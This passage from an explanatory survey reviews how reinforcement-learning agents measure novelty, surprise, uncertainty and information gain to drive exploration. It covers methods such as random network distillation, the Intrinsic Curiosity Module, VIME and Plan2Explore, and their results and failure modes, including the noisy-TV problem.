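APT bases its reward on distance between learned features instead of raw pixels. Agents that first explored with this reward, without any task, later learned simulated control tasks considerably faster. The method doesn't require training a density model, but the agent has to search through stored states.

### Results on *Montezuma's Revenge*

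The authors of most of these methods tested them on *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently got through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. The following table gives average scores:

| Method | Average score | Frames of training |
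|---|---|---|
| Hashed counts from raw pixels (Tang and colleagues) | 0 | 200 million |
| Pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues) | 3,439 | 100 million |
| No bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | About 2 billion |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 | About 2 billion |
| Never Give Up (Badia and colleagues) | 10,400 | 35 billion |
| Average human player | 4,753 | – |

The rows differ in learning algorithm and amount of training as well as in the bonus, so comparisons within a single study are fairest. Adding Burda and colleagues' bonus to an algorithm more than tripled its score. Their best run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. Even agents that received no points found more than half of the rooms.

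On this game, Badia and colleagues' base algorithm scored 2,300 without a bonus and 10,400 with random network distillation alone. Their full method also scored 10,400, so the episodic score did not improve the final result. It did help in *Pitfall!*, where random network distillation scored about zero and the full method averaged 8,400.

The bonuses alone did not solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level ends behind two locked doors, and the agent has only four keys for six doors. To finish the level, it must leave two easier doors locked and forgo the immediate rewards for opening them. Burda and colleagues' agent rarely found this strategy. The researchers concluded that their bonus works for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level.

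Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2019, later solved the game by remembering how to get back to promising places. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) describes its two phases. In the first, the agent explores at random, saves interesting states, returns directly to one of them and explores from there. Once the agent has found a solution, the second phase randomises the game and trains a policy to imitate the solution until the policy works reliably. The first phase requires the agent to return exactly to a saved state, which is easy in a game emulator but usually impossible for a robot. Agent57, a successor to Never Give Up, kept the novelty rewards and added a controller that chooses between more and less exploratory policies.

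### Noise, features and fading bonuses

Random input can defeat a novelty measure because it keeps producing observations the agent has not seen before. Suppose the agent in the three rooms counts each combination of room and lamp separately. The coin room's 98 visits then split into 49 lit and 49 dark, and each combination gives a bonus of 1/√50, or about 0.14. The steady room, which is always lit, gives 0.10. If the coin room's lamp could show a million colours at random, almost every visit would give the full bonus of 1.

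Viteri and colleagues prove that such distractions can affect even an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly. In one example, the agent must choose permanently at the start between inspecting a machine to learn whether an alarm will ever ring and playing with a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule it already knows. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection. In another example, an agent that maximises state entropy moves to a random, uninformative state and stays there. Viteri and colleagues designed these environments to expose the problem, so the proofs do not show how often it occurs in practice.

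Random network distillation solves only part of the problem. Its target is a fixed function of the frame, so the agent earns no reward for failing to predict the next frame, but a frame full of new noise is still unfamiliar. Badia and colleagues showed this with mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Agents using random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, since touching one ended the episode, but they did not explore because they got enough novelty from moving back and forth between two positions.

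To fix this, they chose features that leave out whatever the agent does not control. They trained a network to infer, from two consecutive observations, which action the agent had taken between them. Random wall colours do not help with that task, so training does not encourage the network to represent them. With these features, the agent explored each maze systematically, following one branch to its end before backtracking. The method fails when an action takes more than one step to have a visible effect, because the network receives only two consecutive observations.

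The choice of features matters even without random noise. Tang and colleagues hand-built a hash for *Montezuma's Revenge* from the game's internal memory, including the room number and the player's position. With this hash, the agent scored 5,661 on average. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672, because the agent could collect bonuses by watching enemies move from a distance. Replacing those positions with random numbers gave 3,112, so the real enemies were more distracting than noise. Enemies matter for survival, but their positions are a poor guide to where the agent should go next. Choosing features by hand can avoid this problem, but it builds knowledge of the task into the curiosity signal.

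Bonuses that fade cause a different problem, because the agent must learn to use each one before it disappears. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous moments remained novel because the agent rarely reached them. An episodic memory restores the reward for familiar places in each new game, but it also rewards the agent for revisiting places with nothing left to find.

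## How do agents measure surprise?

A surprise score, unlike most novelty scores, needs a world model, because the agent compares the model's prediction with what it then observes. Most surprise signals reward the agent for either large prediction errors or improbable outcomes.

### The size of an error and the improbability of an event

Suppose an agent predicts that two thermometers will each read 20 degrees, and both read 25. Both predictions are off by 5 degrees, but if the agent expected an error of about 1 degree for the first thermometer and about 10 for the second, the first reading was far less probable. With Gaussian predictions and readings to the nearest degree, the surprisal is about 18 bits for the first reading and 5 bits for the second.

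An event can also be improbable without causing any error. If an agent expects a ball to roll 10 cm left or 10 cm right with equal probability, its average prediction is 0 cm. If the ball then stays still, the error is zero, even though the agent assigned that outcome almost no probability.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) shows that a larger squared error always means a higher surprisal if the agent's predictions are Gaussian and always have the same spread. An agent that rewards itself for squared error therefore acts as if every situation were equally noisy.

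In the three rooms with lamps, counting a lit lamp as 1 and a dark one as 0, the agent can expect the following on its next visit:

| Room | Expected surprisal | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 0.08 bits | 0.01 |
| Coin room | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| New room | 1 bit | 0.25 |

Neither measure distinguishes the coin room from the new room yet. If the new room's lamp is always lit, the room's expected surprisal will fall to 0.08 bits after 98 visits. The coin room's will stay at about 1 bit however often the agent returns, so an agent that maximises surprise will end up there.

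### Schmidhuber's early agents

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent made of two neural networks. The world model predicts the results of the agent's actions and learns to reduce its errors. The controller chooses the actions and is rewarded for those errors, so it learns to seek situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from these situations, its errors shrink and the controller moves on to other situations.

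Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, argues that a well-known method for generating images works the same way. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another predicts whether each image comes from a given collection. The first network is rewarded when the second is wrong.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors works well in many deterministic worlds, but in a random one the agent may stay wherever its errors remain high. Schmidhuber's example is an agent stuck in front of a television showing white noise. An agent can also get stuck in a deterministic world if its model is too weak to learn the pattern. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, instead had the agent seek situations in which it expected to learn something.

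He later tried a different solution, which he dates to 1997. In *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution* (Schmidhuber, 1999), the agent can choose which aspects of events to predict and ignore the random ones. In front of a noisy television, for example, it could predict whether the screen will be on and ignore the individual pixels.

This agent has two modules that bet against each other. They jointly build a small program, or "experiment", that acts on the world and returns yes or no. Each module can predict the answer. If their predictions differ, they may agree to run the experiment, and the loser transfers a fixed amount, such as 1, to the winner. A small penalty for every computing step favours simple experiments.

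Betting on pure noise has an expected profit of zero. If the modules bet 1 on the coin room's lamp, for example, each wins half the time. If one module has learned that the steady room's lamp is lit 99% of the time and the other still bets on dark, the first module's expected profit is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 per bet. This profit disappears once the second module learns the pattern, because the two no longer disagree.

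However, the expected profit from a bet is also zero when neither module can predict the outcome yet. In the new room, neither has an advantage until one of them has learned something about the lamp.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

When an agent sees through a camera, most of its prediction error may come from details that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will keep mispredicting the leaves, so it will stay curious about them forever.

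Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a short list of features instead of the image. It has three parts, all of them neural networks:

- The encoder, written φ, turns a state s into a list of features φ(s). In their experiments it turned four greyscale images of 42 × 42 pixels into 288 numbers.
- The inverse model receives the features of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action a the agent took between them, as in Never Give Up.
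- The forward model receives φ(s) and the action a, and predicts the features of the next state.

After each action, the agent encodes the new state and compares the result with the forward model's prediction, written φ̂(s′). The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between them, multiplied by a constant:

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The constant η (eta) sets the scale of the reward. The agent trains the module on the same experience, weighting the inverse model's error by 0.8 and the forward model's error by 0.2.

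The inverse model determines what the features contain. It has to predict whether the agent turned left or moved forward, so the encoder must keep information about how the view shifted. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so encoding them doesn't help predict the action. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and they produce no reward. The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution. An encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could output the same numbers for every image, which would make prediction perfect and curiosity zero.

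Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include everything that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. Guessing the agent's own actions only guarantees that the features include what the agent controls. If the car's movements reveal nothing about what the agent just did, the encoder may discard the car along with irrelevant details such as leaves.

They tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D game in which the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms. It received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm failed without curiosity but succeeded with curiosity based on errors in predicting either pixels or features. From 350 steps away, only the agents predicting features succeeded, reaching a perfect score in 66% of runs. When white noise replaced 40% of the image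 in the 270-step version, the agents predicting features still achieved a perfect score, while those predicting pixels did much worse.

The module also helped an agent play *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. The agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to avoid or kill enemies, probably because dying returned it to places it could already predict. It never got across a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, so it had no evidence that there was anything on the other side.

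Running out of surprises can undo what an agent has learned. After training on level 1, the agent covered an average distance of 319 on level 3 without further training, but only 97.5 after extra training there with curiosity as its only reward. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent kept getting stuck at a difficult point. It could predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse.

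### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents could learn from prediction error alone. They used 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no points during training, and the researchers used the game scores only to evaluate them.

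The agents also could not see when each game ended, because that can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball into bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive will score well without any curiosity.

The study compared four kinds of features. Ideally, features should be stable (so that the reward doesn't shift as they change), compact and sufficient, meaning that they keep everything important. None of the four clearly had all three properties:

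| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment |
| Outputs of a fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Features from an inverse model | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |
| Features from an autoencoder, trained to compress images | No | Yes | Yes | Often good, but unstable |

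The random network did surprisingly well, considering that it learns nothing. Inverse-model features beat it in only 55% of the Atari games. They did better on new material, though: agents using them transferred what they had learned in *Super Mario Bros.* to a level with different colours, while agents using random features did not. Burda and colleagues tested this on only two pairs of levels.

Some agents became skilled players. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, while losing resets the wall to a familiar state. In *Pong*, two curious agents learned to keep the ball in play so long that they broke the game's emulator. With more parallel training, the *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels.

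These results partly reflect the choice of games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers build games to lead players from one new challenge to the next, so a curious agent often scores well. But in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than one that acted at random.

### The noisy TV problem

The researchers did not see agents getting stuck on randomness in these games, so they built a test for it. They started with a maze of nine rooms that gave a reward of 1 for reaching the far end. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, whereas curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel.

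The television drastically slowed learning for agents using either random or inverse-model features, though some eventually learned to reach the goal in this maze consistently.

A better world model doesn't remove the error, because even an agent that knows the exact probability of every channel can't predict which will come next. Its average surprisal equals the entropy of the channel distribution. For eight equally likely channels, this is 3 bits per button press, and it doesn't fall however long the agent keeps pressing.

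This test explains why the Intrinsic Curiosity Module coped with white noise but not the television. The white noise appeared regardless of what the agent did, so it was useless for guessing actions. A change of channel shows that the agent pressed the button. Training the inverse model therefore pushes the encoder to represent the television.

### Attempts to keep prediction error

One group of remedies looks for better features. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, train an encoder to keep as little of the image as it can while still predicting what comes next. Random details are useless for prediction, so the encoder should drop them even if the agent can trigger them. Their reward is a weighted sum of a novelty score and a compressed error score:

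error score = log(1 + error/average error)

An average error gives a score of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and an error 100 times larger gives 4.6. This limits the effect of extreme errors, but the agent is still rewarded for watching noise. If it watches only television, its errors in predicting the television become the average and still score 0.69 each, while a transition it predicts perfectly scores 0. The method therefore depends on the encoder, or on the novelty score fading, to discourage the agent from watching noise.

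In Meng and Cui's tests, the method explored much more efficiently than the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm. It was not consistently better in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both tasks are deterministic in their standard form, so they show little about how well the method handles noise.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested the effect of noise by adding an action to MountainCar that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The study divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. An agent rewarded for prediction errors in inverse-model features visited 90.9% of the cells without the extra action and only 12.8% with it. As with the television, the random numbers reveal which action the agent chose.

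Another remedy estimates the noise and subtracts it. In a method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in 2022, the world model outputs both a prediction and an estimate of how much the outcome will vary. The reward is

intrinsic reward = squared error − λ × estimated variance

where λ (lambda) controls how much to subtract. In the coin room, the squared error is 0.25 and a well-trained model would also estimate a variance of 0.25. With λ at 1, the reward is zero, as it should be.

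The new room is harder to reward correctly. If the agent calculates the variance from its prediction of 0.5, it again gets 0.25, so it receives no reward for the room it should explore. If the variance estimate starts near zero, the agent receives the full 0.25 for the new room, but also for any source of noise it hasn't met before. It then has to observe the noise for a while to learn that it is noise.

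Hou and colleagues observed this delay in a test with images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same next image, while another led to a random digit. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding both, and until then it gave the higher reward for the random digits. In MountainCar, its coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2% when the researchers added noise. Even 33.0% is low, so the method also explored badly without noise. Hou and colleagues ran these tests to promote a competing method, which rewards the fall in error, and the noise-subtracting method's developers might have tuned it better.

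Subtraction would be easy if the agent knew the size of the noise in advance. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a world where this can be calculated, a grid of 30 × 30 cells in which half the cells show 200 random black or white pixels on every visit. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The total error, measured as a distance, is therefore at least

√(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07

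An agent that rewards itself for raw error receives about 7 or more on every visit to the random half, while its reward in the other half shrinks as it learns. Once its model is fully trained, subtracting the minimum error of 7.07 in the random half would remove the agent's attraction to that half. Outside a test world like this, the agent has to estimate the minimum error separately for each situation, and it can't do that reliably without data.

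### Eighteen definitions of surprise

Researchers who study surprise in people also use many different formulas. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare ten measures, eight of which have two versions, for a total of 18 definitions. They sort these into four kinds by what they measure:

| Kind | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction surprise | How unexpected the observation is | Surprisal, absolute error, squared error |
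| Change-point detection surprise | How much better the observation fits the agent's original belief than its current one | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | How badly the observation fits the agent's belief, with more weight when the agent is confident | Confidence corrected surprise |
| Information gain surprise | How far the observation changes the agent's beliefs or predictions | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

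Earlier authors called the last kind "enlightenment" and grouped the other three as "puzzlement". Pathak's and Burda's rewards are both prediction surprise. The Bayes factor, which can signal that the world has changed, divides the probability of an observation under the agent's original belief by its probability under the current belief. It is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a dark lamp in the steady room and 1 for either outcome in the coin room.

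Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises with the other. One such pair is surprisal and the simpler measure 1 − p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the outcome. If one of these predicts how much a person's pupils widen, the other can predict it equally well.

This equivalence doesn't carry over to rewards, because an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and the averages of the two measures can rank situations differently. Suppose a fourth room has a lamp that is dark three-quarters of the time and otherwise shows one of 1,000 equally likely colours. An agent that knows these probabilities expects an average surprisal of 3.3 bits there, compared with 1 bit in the coin room. The average of 1 − p is 0.44 in the fourth room and 0.5 in the coin room. The agent would therefore choose the fourth room if it maximised surprisal and the coin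 room if it maximised 1 − p.

The measures also differ in how much of the agent's belief they use. Errors use only its best guess, and surprisal uses only the probability it gave to the outcome. Both are the same in the coin room and the new room, so no formula based on them alone can distinguish the rooms. To do that, a measure must use the whole belief, including how sure the agent is that the lamp's chance of being lit is close to 0.5.

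Confidence-corrected surprise may still favour the wrong room. It is about 2.3 bits for either outcome in the coin room and 0.4 bits in the new room, because the agent holds a much firmer belief about the coin room. Used as a reward, it would send the agent back to the coin room, although it may describe how surprised a confident person feels. Information gain favours the new room, because a single visit there changes the agent's belief far more.

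## How do agents measure uncertainty and its reduction?

An agent can score its uncertainty about an outcome before the outcome happens, whereas it can score surprise only afterward. Berlyne measured uncertainty as the entropy of the outcomes an animal thinks possible. Macedo and Cardoso built this measure into their exploring agents in 2005. As Wu describes the method, an agent divides each object into parts it knows and parts it is unsure of, such as what the object is for. It scores the known parts for novelty and the uncertain parts for entropy, then goes to the object with the highest combined score.

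This works when a visit removes the uncertainty. Once the agent learns what a building is for, the entropy of that part falls to zero. But in the coin room the entropy stays at 1 bit, so an agent that maximises entropy alone is drawn to noise, as a surprise-seeking agent is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

More data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. The agent's uncertainty about the coin room is now almost entirely aleatoric, while much of its uncertainty about the new room is epistemic.

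In practice, whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the learner as well as the world. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm pushing a bunch of keys. Physics determines where every key ends up, but the robot's world model may never learn to predict it, in which case the outcome is effectively random for that robot.

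### Information gain

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Let p(θ) be the weight the agent gives to a possible world θ before it observes x, and p(θ|x) the weight afterwards. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one:

information gain = Σ p(θ|x) log₂ [p(θ|x)/p(θ)]

The sum runs over all possible worlds, and becomes an integral when θ can take any value in a range. It is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged.

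In the three rooms, θ is a lamp's chance of being lit. The agent's belief about the new room starts uniform, with weight 1 on every θ. Seeing a lit lamp changes the weight to 2θ, and the divergence between the old and new beliefs is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.279 bits. Seeing a dark lamp would give the same divergence.

In the steady room, the gain depends heavily on whether the lamp is lit. Another lit lamp would give less than 0.0001 bits. A dark lamp would give about 0.60 bits, more than twice as much as a first visit to the new room, but the agent expects a dark lamp only once in 100 visits. The expected gain is therefore about 0.006 bits, and an agent needs this number to decide where to go next.

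### Why surprisal mixes learning with noise

Expected surprisal is the sum of the two kinds of uncertainty:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + aleatoric entropy

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove this for an agent whose predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly. The argument takes three steps:

1. Bayes' rule gives p(θ|x) = p(θ) × p(x|θ)/q(x). Here p(x|θ) is the probability of x in world θ, and q(x) is the agent's own prediction, the average of p(x|θ) over its belief.
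2. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives −log q(x) = log [p(θ|x)/p(θ)] − log p(x|θ).
3. Now average both sides over every combination of θ and x, weighted by how probable the agent thinks it. The left side becomes the expected surprisal. The first term on the right becomes the expected information gain. The last term becomes the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ, which is the aleatoric entropy.

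For the next visit to each room, in bits:

| Room | Expected surprisal | Expected information gain | Aleatoric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| Coin room | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| New room | 1 | 0.279 | 0.721 |

The new room offers almost 40 times as much information as the coin room, but this advantage shrinks with experience. If the new room's lamp also behaves like a fair coin, the expected gain falls to 0.158 bits after two visits with evenly split outcomes and to 0.058 bits after ten.

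Elmoznino and colleagues tested agents that chose where to measure an unknown function. The measurement area was patterned like a checkerboard, with much noisier readings in some squares than in others. Agents trained to maximise surprisal preferred the noisy squares, and the data they collected were less useful for predicting the function than data from random points. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, agents trained to maximise surprisal did about as well as agents trained on the task itself when the feedback was accurate, but worse than random guessing when one colour made the feedback unreliable.

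An imperfect world model adds a third term to the identity, the divergence between the exact Bayesian prediction and the agent's prediction. This term is never negative, so surprisal is also too high where the model is poor.

The identity also appears in active inference, a theory in which agents act both to reach preferred observations and to reduce uncertainty. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) defines the "epistemic value" of an action as the entropy of the expected observations minus their "ambiguity", the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state of the world. Here the belief is about the present state, not about how the world works. If the lamp's state on each visit is treated as hidden until the agent looks, every visit to the coin room has an epistemic value of 1 bit, however well the agent knows the lamp's chances, so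 a curiosity signal that should fade on noise needs beliefs about θ.

### From counts to Bayesian neural networks

In 1995, Storck and colleagues rewarded an agent with the divergence between its beliefs before and after each observation. Their agent learned about worlds in which the same action in the same state can have different results. In a small world, an agent can form these beliefs by counting how often each action led from one state to another, as the agent in the three rooms counts lit and dark lamps.

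Counting fails in larger worlds because the table of counts becomes too large. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) considers a simulated walking robot whose state and action together take 26 numbers to describe. Even if the agent divided each number into only ten ranges, its table would need 10²⁶ entries. A neural network can replace the table, but exact Bayesian updating would require an integral over all possible settings of the network's weights, which is intractable.

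VIME approximates the belief with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single value. The agent's curiosity signal is

intrinsic reward = divergence(new weights ‖ old weights)

After each action, the agent calculates how far one training step on the new observation would move these distributions. If the step shifts a weight's mean by d and leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, that weight adds d²/(2σ²) to the divergence between the old and new distributions, measured with natural logarithms. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 when σ is 1 and 0.5 when σ is 0.1, so the same shift counts for much more when the agent is more certain of the weight. The agent then divides the total divergence by a typical recent value to keep the scale steady.

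Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated tasks with rare rewards. The agent had to drive a car out of a valley, swing a pole upright or make a running robot advance five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases. These results show that the signal helps exploration, but the tasks included no deliberate source of noise, so they didn't test whether it resists distraction.

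The agents in these experiments observed at most 33 numbers, not images, and their world models had only one or two small hidden layers. Each agent still stored up to 100,000 observations and trained its world model for 500 steps in every round. In the hardest task, where a swimming robot collects apples and avoids bombs, these figures rose to a million observations and 5,000 steps. Aubret and colleagues note that VIME's benefits had been shown only in simple environments and that computing its reward can take a lot of processing. They suspect that rigorous information-gain formulas perform weakly because the reduction in uncertainty is hard to recover from a neural network.

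One reason may be that VIME treats all the weights as independent. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced this with an approximation that allows correlated weights, without changing the rest of the learning algorithm. The agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks in the comparison.

### Disagreement between models

An agent can also estimate information gain without calculating how its beliefs would change. By the identity, expected information gain is total entropy minus aleatoric entropy. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, show that this equals the disagreement among the worlds the agent considers possible, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

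disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

In practice, the agent trains an ensemble, a group of world models that start with different random weights and learn from different samples of its experience. The models should make similar predictions where the agent has plenty of data, but can differ where it has little.

Pathak and colleagues use a simpler measure, the variance of the models' predictions. With K models, where fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction:

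intrinsic reward = (1/K) × Σ ‖fₖ − f̄‖²

Suppose the agent in the three rooms has five models that predict the chance of a lit lamp as follows:

| Room | Five predictions | Variance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Exact information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin room | 0.43, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |
| New room | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.26 bits | 0.279 bits |

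Both measures clearly favour the new room. Disagreement fades in the coin room because models trained to minimise squared error learn to predict the average outcome, so all five eventually predict 0.5 even though none can predict the next lamp.

Variance compares only the models' average predictions, so it can miss disagreements that the Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect. For example, one model may predict that a ball will stay still while another predicts that it will roll 10 cm left or right with equal probability. Both average predictions are 0 cm, so the variance is zero, even though a single observation would show which model is wrong.

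Pathak and colleagues first tested their disagreement reward on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough experience, disagreement fell almost to zero for both, but prediction error stayed higher for the 1s. Disagreement also worked better than prediction error in a maze with a noisy TV. In ordinary Atari games, which contain little randomness, it did about as well as prediction error or slightly better. It outperformed earlier methods in versions where the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen.

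They also showed that rewarding the variance of the models' errors did much worse than rewarding the variance of their predictions, because two models that are equally wrong in opposite directions disagree but have the same error. Dropout, which gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off random units, also did worse than an ensemble in the games with repeated actions.

Because this reward depends only on predictions, an agent can calculate how to change an action to increase disagreement without first trying the action. Pathak and colleagues used this method to train a robot arm, which learned to touch objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. In 80 test actions with unfamiliar objects, it touched one about 67% of the time, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. But the prediction-error agent learned by ordinary trial and error,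 so the two trained agents differed in training method as well as reward. In simulation, calculating the changes directly made learning from disagreement about ten times faster, which suggests that the training method accounts for much of the robot's advantage.

### Planning towards uncertainty

VIME and prediction error reward the agent for places it has already visited. The agent then learns to return there, even though it may have gained most of the information on the first visit. Disagreement between models' predictions can be computed before the agent observes an outcome, so the agent can instead seek out places where it expects to learn.

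Shyam and colleagues' method, MAX, does this by exploring inside its own models:

1. The agent imagines sequences of actions, picking one model from the ensemble at random to predict each step.
2. It searches for a policy that leads to the most disagreement.
3. It follows that policy in the real environment, adds the results to its data and retrains the models.

One test of MAX used a chain of 50 states in which the agent could move left or right. In about half of the states the two actions were swapped, so the agent could not reach the far end by always choosing "right". MAX tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes, while two established exploration methods had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes. Adding a state with random outcomes slowed MAX down, but it still explored the whole chain.

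In a larger test, a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, by which point methods that did not plan had got about halfway. But neither MAX nor the methods it was compared with could use the models they learned to plan for tasks in this maze, because small prediction errors add up over a long route.

MAX needs more computation than the methods it outperformed. It also adds up the disagreement along a route as if learning from one step did not affect the value of the next. In the chain, this led the agent to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states, although repeating a loop would usually teach it less than the first pass.

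*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, first learns a world model that compresses each image into a short description and predicts how the description will change. Five small networks then each predict the features of the next image. The reward is the variance of their predictions, as in Pathak and colleagues' method, except that the agent divides the sum by K − 1 instead of K.

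The agent trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences, so it can try thousands of possibilities between real actions. The variance approximates information gain if every outcome is assumed to be equally noisy, because aleatoric entropy is then constant and only the disagreement can vary. This assumption simplifies the calculation, but the reward then measures only what the agent could learn about average outcomes.

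Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as standing, walking and flipping. The agent first explored without any task reward, usually for a million steps. They then gave it a task, and it learned a policy inside its world model without further practice. It outperformed versions of MAX and prediction-error curiosity they had adapted to the same world model. On many tasks it came close to Dreamer, an agent that had received task rewards throughout. The comparison used three runs per method.

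Later work in robotics continues to use these signals. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) estimates information gain from an ensemble or dropout, lets a robot explore without a task, then trains a policy. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a curiosity signal from a world model to collect images that improve a robot's vision.

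### Where the estimates go wrong

Information gain depends on the agent's prior, its belief before it has any data. Three agents could all predict a 50% chance of a lit lamp in the new room but expect different gains from looking. An agent certain that the lamp behaves like a fair coin expects to gain nothing. An agent whose prior is uniform over the lamp's probability of being lit expects 0.279 bits. An agent certain that the lamp is either always lit or always dark, but unsure which, expects a full bit. An agent that starts out wrongly certain will see no reason to check, and no observation would change its belief. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the reward matches the true expected gain only if the agent's prior matches the range of environments it may encounter.

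An ensemble also has an implicit prior, set by the networks' design and starting weights, which determine what they predict where they have no data. If the lamps in earlier rooms were almost always lit, all five models might confidently predict a lit lamp in the new room. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, and the agent would skip a room it has no data on. Different starting weights and training samples make this less likely but don't rule it out.

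Using more models gives a better sample of the possibilities but takes more computing resources. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single world model. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) trained MAX with 32 models and found that its adversarial method significantly outperformed MAX when MAX used a smaller ensemble. Plan2Explore uses fewer resources because its five small networks share a world model, so only the final prediction is repeated.

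The computation these methods require may also help explain a gap in the evidence. When Aubret and colleagues collected scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard hard game, for their 2023 survey, they found none for VIME or any of the ensemble methods they listed, so they could not compare these methods directly with novelty bonuses on that game.

Elmoznino and colleagues try to avoid both explicit inference and ensembles by using a pretrained sequence model, which adjusts its predictions as it receives new observations. They prove that no formula based on a finite number of the model's predictions gives the expected information gain in every environment. But their estimates approach the correct value over long sequences when each experiment's result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown θ, as in the three rooms.

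## How do agents measure change?

Researchers use "change" to mean three things. The first is a difference the agent observes between one moment and another, as when the coin room's lamp is lit on one visit and dark on the next. The second is a difference the agent caused, for example by pressing a switch. The third is a shift in the rules of the world, as would happen if the steady room's lamp began to fail. Berlyne's definition covers any difference between moments, whatever its cause. An agent that needs to know the cause has to do more than compare observations.

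### Differences between observations

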